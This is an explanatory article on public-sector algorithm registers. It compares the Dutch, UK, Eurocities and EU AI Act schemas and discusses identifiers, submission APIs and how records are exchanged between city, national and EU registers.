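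Even a field for bias might miss some harm. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in April that, according to the Dutch data protection authority, shortcomings in scan car enforcement harmed disabled people and those who struggle with digital parking systems. An official who considered only whether the software reads everyone's number plate equally well could truthfully report no bias in the data. To find the problem, the official would have to consider the whole process, including how people register their right to park.

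### Why a required field can still be useless

Peljto and colleagues compared the two schemas as background to an audit of two German platforms that list AI systems. They considered the Eurocities standard more ambitious, but observed that its fields are unstructured free text and that marking a field "required" has no force when participation is voluntary. A city that buys its software could write "held by the supplier" under training data and still have a complete record. Automated checks can find blank fields, but they can't easily identify answers like this one that don't describe the data.

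The audit by Peljto and colleagues found a similar problem with unused fields. The German federal platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, has fields for data protection impact assessments, but the federal bodies had left them blank, without explaining why, for every system the researchers analysed. The researchers concluded that what matters is whether the information is in the register and whether the public can understand and use it.

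Dutch records on scan cars show this. Almere, unlike Amsterdam, filled in the considerations field in its Algorithm Register entry. It wrote that scanning supplements manual enforcement and that it had carried out a DPIA, but did not weigh advantages against disadvantages. In the field for links to its legal basis, it entered a phrase about the public interest instead of a link. Entries can be inconsistent even when municipalities choose from a fixed list. Amsterdam classes its parking control as an impactful algorithm, whereas Rotterdam put a similar system under "other algorithms" in the Algorithm Register entry *Parking control*.

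A human editor can catch some of this. The UK's ATRS team reads every record before publication and sends questions to the body that wrote it. The team checks that the record is clear and complete but doesn't assess whether the tool is sound. A city using the Eurocities schema could set up a similar check by having a colleague from another department read each draft.

Peljto and colleagues also criticise both schemas for having no field that links to a model card or a datasheet, the standard technical summaries of a model and a dataset. The UK guidance offers something similar, a dataset card that teams can attach to their records. The Dutch Interior Ministry's GitHub account, MinBZK, hosts a separate reporting standard with cards for systems, models and assessments. Dutch officials with such a card can already link to it in the technical operation field, where the ministry encourages links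 to further documentation for complex models.

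## Passing a record from a city register to a national one

Ideally, a city with its own register would describe an algorithm once and send the same record to the national register. This requires three things. First, each field has to mean the same thing in both registers. Otherwise, information ends up in the wrong place, like the objection procedure that Amsterdam described under risks in its parking record. Second, software has to be able to read the record, which is easy with formats such as CSV and JSON. Third, each algorithm needs an identifier that both registers use, such as a number or web address. Without one, the national register can't reliably tell an update from a new entry.

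In Germany, where public platforms lack shared identifiers, Lorenz found that the same AI applications sometimes appeared on several platforms under different names or with conflicting descriptions. Peljto and colleagues summarise this finding from Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a German national register.

### Submitting a record to the Dutch register

A Dutch public body starts by emailing the Algorithm Register's team to arrange an introduction, according to the register's *Register your algorithm* page. It can then submit records through an online form or an API (an interface that lets one program send data to another), the two options listed on the register's *Participate* page.

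Most of the form's features help people write. It checks spelling, shows how complete a description is and keeps earlier drafts, according to the Algorithm Register release notes. Since February 2024, it has also offered templates from suppliers, starting with nine from companies that mainly serve municipalities. Amsterdam later contributed a template for its system for handling reports about public space. Templates help towns that buy the same software describe it consistently, but a supplier can't know how each town's staff check the results, so officials still need to write that part.

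The API allows a body to manage its records from its own software. Deeploy makes software that runs and monitors AI models, and its manual *Algorithm Register* explains how this works. An administrator enters the identifier that the register gave the organisation, and a user obtains a short-lived access token. The user can then create a record or link a running model to an existing one by entering the record's algorithm ID, or "lars code". When the user updates a record's text, the software sends the new version to the register, where a colleague can review and publish it. The user can also withdraw a record.

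The Dutch route meets the requirement for a machine-readable format. Anyone can also download the whole register as an Excel or CSV file, in Dutch or in machine-translated English. Records can differ in structure, because public bodies may keep old ones in earlier versions of the schema. The Excel download puts each version on a separate tab, so a researcher who wants a single table has to match the fields across versions first.

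A city's fields may differ in meaning from the national ones, depending on the city. Ministerie van BZK lets local registers add fields or organise them differently, but new records in the national register must follow version 1.0 of the Publication Standard. A city with a different schema has to match its fields to the national ones and decide what to do with information that fits none of them.

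### Which number identifies a Dutch record

The ministry removed the field for a national identifier from the schema in version 1.0, without giving a reason in its list of changes. The register evidently still numbers its records, since Deeploy's users need the lars code to link to a record. But that number belongs to the register's system, and cities no longer fill it in.

The schema has two other fields that can connect a national record to a local one. The first holds the record number that the organisation uses in its internal database or register. Since the organisation's name must come from a standard government list, the name and number together could identify a record uniquely. But the number is optional, and the website never displays it.

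The second is a link to the source record. The ministry's help text describes it as the address where the body recorded the algorithm earlier, "in machine-readable format". Software could use such a link to fetch the original and check whether the two records still match. However, the ministry's example is the home page of a fictional municipality's register. If a city follows that example, a reader has to search for the right entry, and a program may not find it.

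The schema also allows only one organisation per record, so ten municipalities that use the same parking software need ten records. This makes sense because each may use the software differently, but no field shows that the ten records concern the same product. The supplier field helps only if every municipality writes the supplier's name the same way. The website's suggestions of similar descriptions are useful for browsing but can't serve as identifiers. For example, the suggestions for Amsterdam's internal chatbot include the customer service chatbots of Montferland and Gennep.

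### Amsterdam and Rotterdam

When the national register opened in December 2022, the Ministerie van BZK planned for it to collect information automatically from local registers, while bodies without their own register would enter records directly. By July 2023, bodies could submit records through the web form or from their own registers, as State Secretary Van Huffelen told two members of parliament in *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023). This fell short of the original plan because the submission API requires the city to send each change, whereas a national register that collected records itself could pick up changes the city had forgotten to send.

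According to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one on 1 January 2025, which was more efficient and reduced the city's management costs. The city therefore now publishes only nationally. This removes the risk of two public versions that disagree, but Amsterdam can now publish only what fits the national fields.

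The city's staff probably edit its records by hand. On the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page, 36 records were last changed on 10 September 2025, between 8:47 and 15:20 and often only a few minutes apart. An automatic transfer would probably have updated them all at about the same time, so someone seems to have worked through a list in the web form. These timestamps do not show how the city moved its records at the time of the merger.

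In one of those 36 records, the Algorithm Register's *ChatAmsterdam* entry, the source link field contains a Dutch sentence explaining that the source is an internal repository open only to city employees. The schema requires a valid web address there, so either the register did not check the field or the check did not work. The explanation is helpful to a human reader, but a program cannot use it as a link.

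Rotterdam still publishes both locally and nationally. *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025), the framework that the city's executive put to its council, describes three registers. The internal one is for staff and includes tools still in development and the names of the officials responsible for them. The other two are the city's public register, which lists the applications Rotterdam uses, and the national register. A specialist called the algorithm expert enters the records, with information from the officials who run each process.

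Versteeg does not explain whether the expert copies records from one register to another or sends them with software. Either is possible, since the city has only 28 records in the national register, few enough to maintain by hand.

The national schema's fields are a bigger obstacle for Rotterdam than the method of transfer. Rotterdam's framework requires the city to record each application's performance requirements, internally and externally, but the national schema has no field for performance. The city can put this information in a field meant for something else, such as technical operation, or omit it from the national version. If the city omits it, a resident who reads only the national record won't know what standard the city expects the tool to meet.

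### Sending a record to GOV.UK

The UK procedure is simpler and less automated. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* page, a team completes the template in Excel or Google Sheets and emails it to the ATRS team. The ATRS team reviews the record and publishes it on GOV.UK. The government does not seem to offer an API for submitting records, or a bulk download like the Dutch one.

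A council that publishes on GOV.UK uses the same template as a ministry, so the fields mean the same for both. If the council also has its own register, it could write a small program to fill in the spreadsheet from its existing data, but someone would still have to email the file. The council would have to repeat this for each update unless it agreed on another procedure with the ATRS team.

The ATRS has no shared identifier for records. Its fifty fields include an identifier for the supplier but none for the tool or the record. The closest substitute is the published page's GOV.UK address, which the council could add to its own record. The council could also use the template's website field to link the ATRS record to its local page. These links would help readers, but the council would have to maintain them itself.

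Scotland has a separate AI register. According to Peljto and colleagues, it runs on the platform that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers used and does not define its own schema. There is no sign that it connects automatically to GOV.UK, so a Scottish body that wanted its record in both places would probably have to complete the UK template separately.

### From one city network to another country

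No official mapping between the Eurocities standard and the ATRS seems to exist.

Eurocities tried to make its schema part of wider work on connecting cities' systems. That work includes minimal interoperability mechanisms, which are small sets of shared requirements that let cities exchange data without buying the same technology. The fifth, MIM5, deals with fair and transparent AI. At a MIM5 workshop in March 2023, Eurocities presented its standard as "a common data schema for interoperable algorithm registers". The slides showed the schema and registers alongside contract clauses that cities can use to get information from suppliers. The presentation ended with governance, procurement and implementation as topics for discussion.

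Nothing suggests that MIM5 later made the schema a requirement. Even if it had, two cities that wanted to exchange records would still have to set up the exchange themselves and agree on how to recognise updates. The JSON version of the schema would help by letting each city produce files that the other's software can read, with a shared core of common fields.

A Dutch city could not submit a Eurocities record to the national register unchanged, even if the Eurocities schema turned out to be identical to the Dutch version 0.3.1. The register accepts only version 1.0 for new descriptions, so the city would have to make changes such as choosing a publication category and combining its separate descriptions of source data and training data.

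In its *Comparison of Reporting Standards*, the Dutch Ministerie van BZK looked for a way to record assessments and technical tests. It called the British standard, the ATRS, "interesting" but proposed building on one of two model card formats instead. It did not match the ATRS fields to those of the Dutch register.

### Are national schemas becoming more alike?

If governments copied each other's schemas, records would be easier to exchange even without official mappings. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, looked for such copying. They collected 8,368 records from national and international registers covering 72 countries and grouped the registers' fields under 23 common headings.

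For each pair of registers, Das and Guha divided the number of headings both covered by the number at least one covered. A score of 1 would mean that the two covered the same headings. The average was 0.53, with scores ranging from 0.21 to 0.85. All the registers gave the system's name and the responsible organisation, and most also gave a description and a status. Few covered legal basis or outside evaluation.

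The researchers then tested whether registers adopted at about the same time were more alike. Pairs adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs further apart. When the researchers shuffled the adoption dates at random, a gap at least this large appeared about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. They also found no clear grouping by region.

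This is weak evidence that governments don't copy each other. The study left out city registers, so it missed Amsterdam's influence on the Dutch schema. Including Amsterdam would not have helped much, because its register opened 27 months before the Dutch one and the test would have put the pair in the "further apart" group. The test counts copying as evidence against convergence when a government takes time to study an older register first.

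The study also seems to misclassify the UK register. Das and Guha report that only the Dutch and US schemas have fields for risks and that only the US one has a field for appeals, but the UK template has fields for both. The researchers may have classified the UK register from a summary of its records rather than from the full template, which would also help explain why they found its records almost entirely complete. The UK's similarity scores are therefore unreliable, but they affect only 15 of the 120 pairs, so correcting them would probably not change the overall result.

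### Finding the same algorithm in two registers

Das and Guha also checked how many records in national registers appear in Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU collection of examples of new technology in government. The number of distinct records is the total from both sources minus the matches, which for the Netherlands is 1,507 + 168 − 9 = 1,666.

| Country | National register | Tech Watch | Matches | Distinct records | Matches as share of distinct |
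|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 1,666 | 0.5% |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 262 | 2.3% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 183 | 9.3% |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 196 | 24.5% |

The Dutch percentage is bound to be low because the national register is so much larger than Tech Watch. Even if the register contained every Dutch record in Tech Watch, the share would be only 11%. The share of each country's Tech Watch records that also appear in its national register is more informative. It is 5.4% for the Netherlands and 4.4% for the UK, compared with 74% for Norway.

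The true overlap could be higher, because the study counted only matches that the researchers had verified by hand. The sources shared no identifiers, so the researchers compared titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions. This produced 490 possible pairs across all the countries, of which they accepted 81. They could easily have missed an algorithm that had a different name in each source.

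Much of the gap is probably real, however. About 41% of all Tech Watch records describe pilots, while 91% of records in the Dutch register describe systems in use. A shared identifier would make the comparison much quicker and show which systems really are missing from one of the sources, but their contents would still differ because they cover different things.

Das and Guha suggest that registers agree on a small core of fields, such as a system ID, the responsible organisation, the status and the date of the last update. Each register could add its own fields on subjects such as risks and procurement. This looks more realistic than a single shared schema. The Dutch register already has most of the core fields. The main addition would be the system ID, which would partly restore a field that the Dutch ministry removed in version 1.0.

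### The EU database as a common destination

The EU database of high-risk AI systems could in principle receive information from both cities and national bodies. Most of it will be public, but Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, deals with all three requirements for exchange. It sets out what each kind of organisation has to enter and requires the public information to be machine-readable. The supplier registers a system first, and a public authority that uses the system then registers that use and links to the supplier's entry. Two cities with the same product would therefore link to the same entry, which would solve the problem that the Dutch rule of one organisation per record leaves open.

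The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Public bodies will probably have to start registering these systems around December 2027, when the duty to assess them begins.

The database will bring together only a small part of what the registers contain. The Dutch register, for example, has 41 high-risk records, less than 3% of its total, and Amsterdam's parking control is not among them. UK public bodies are outside the EU and have no general duty to register in the database.

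A record in a city or national register does not count as registration in the EU database. Dekker-Abdulaziz and colleagues record that Van Huffelen wanted the Dutch rules to fit the Act closely so that officials would not face new obligations each time. But the government has since shelved its plan to require use of the national register by law, and that law could have joined the two procedures. For now, Dutch cities should expect to register their high-risk systems separately in the EU database. They can use their category A records as a first list of what to enter, and reuse some of the text about impact assessments.
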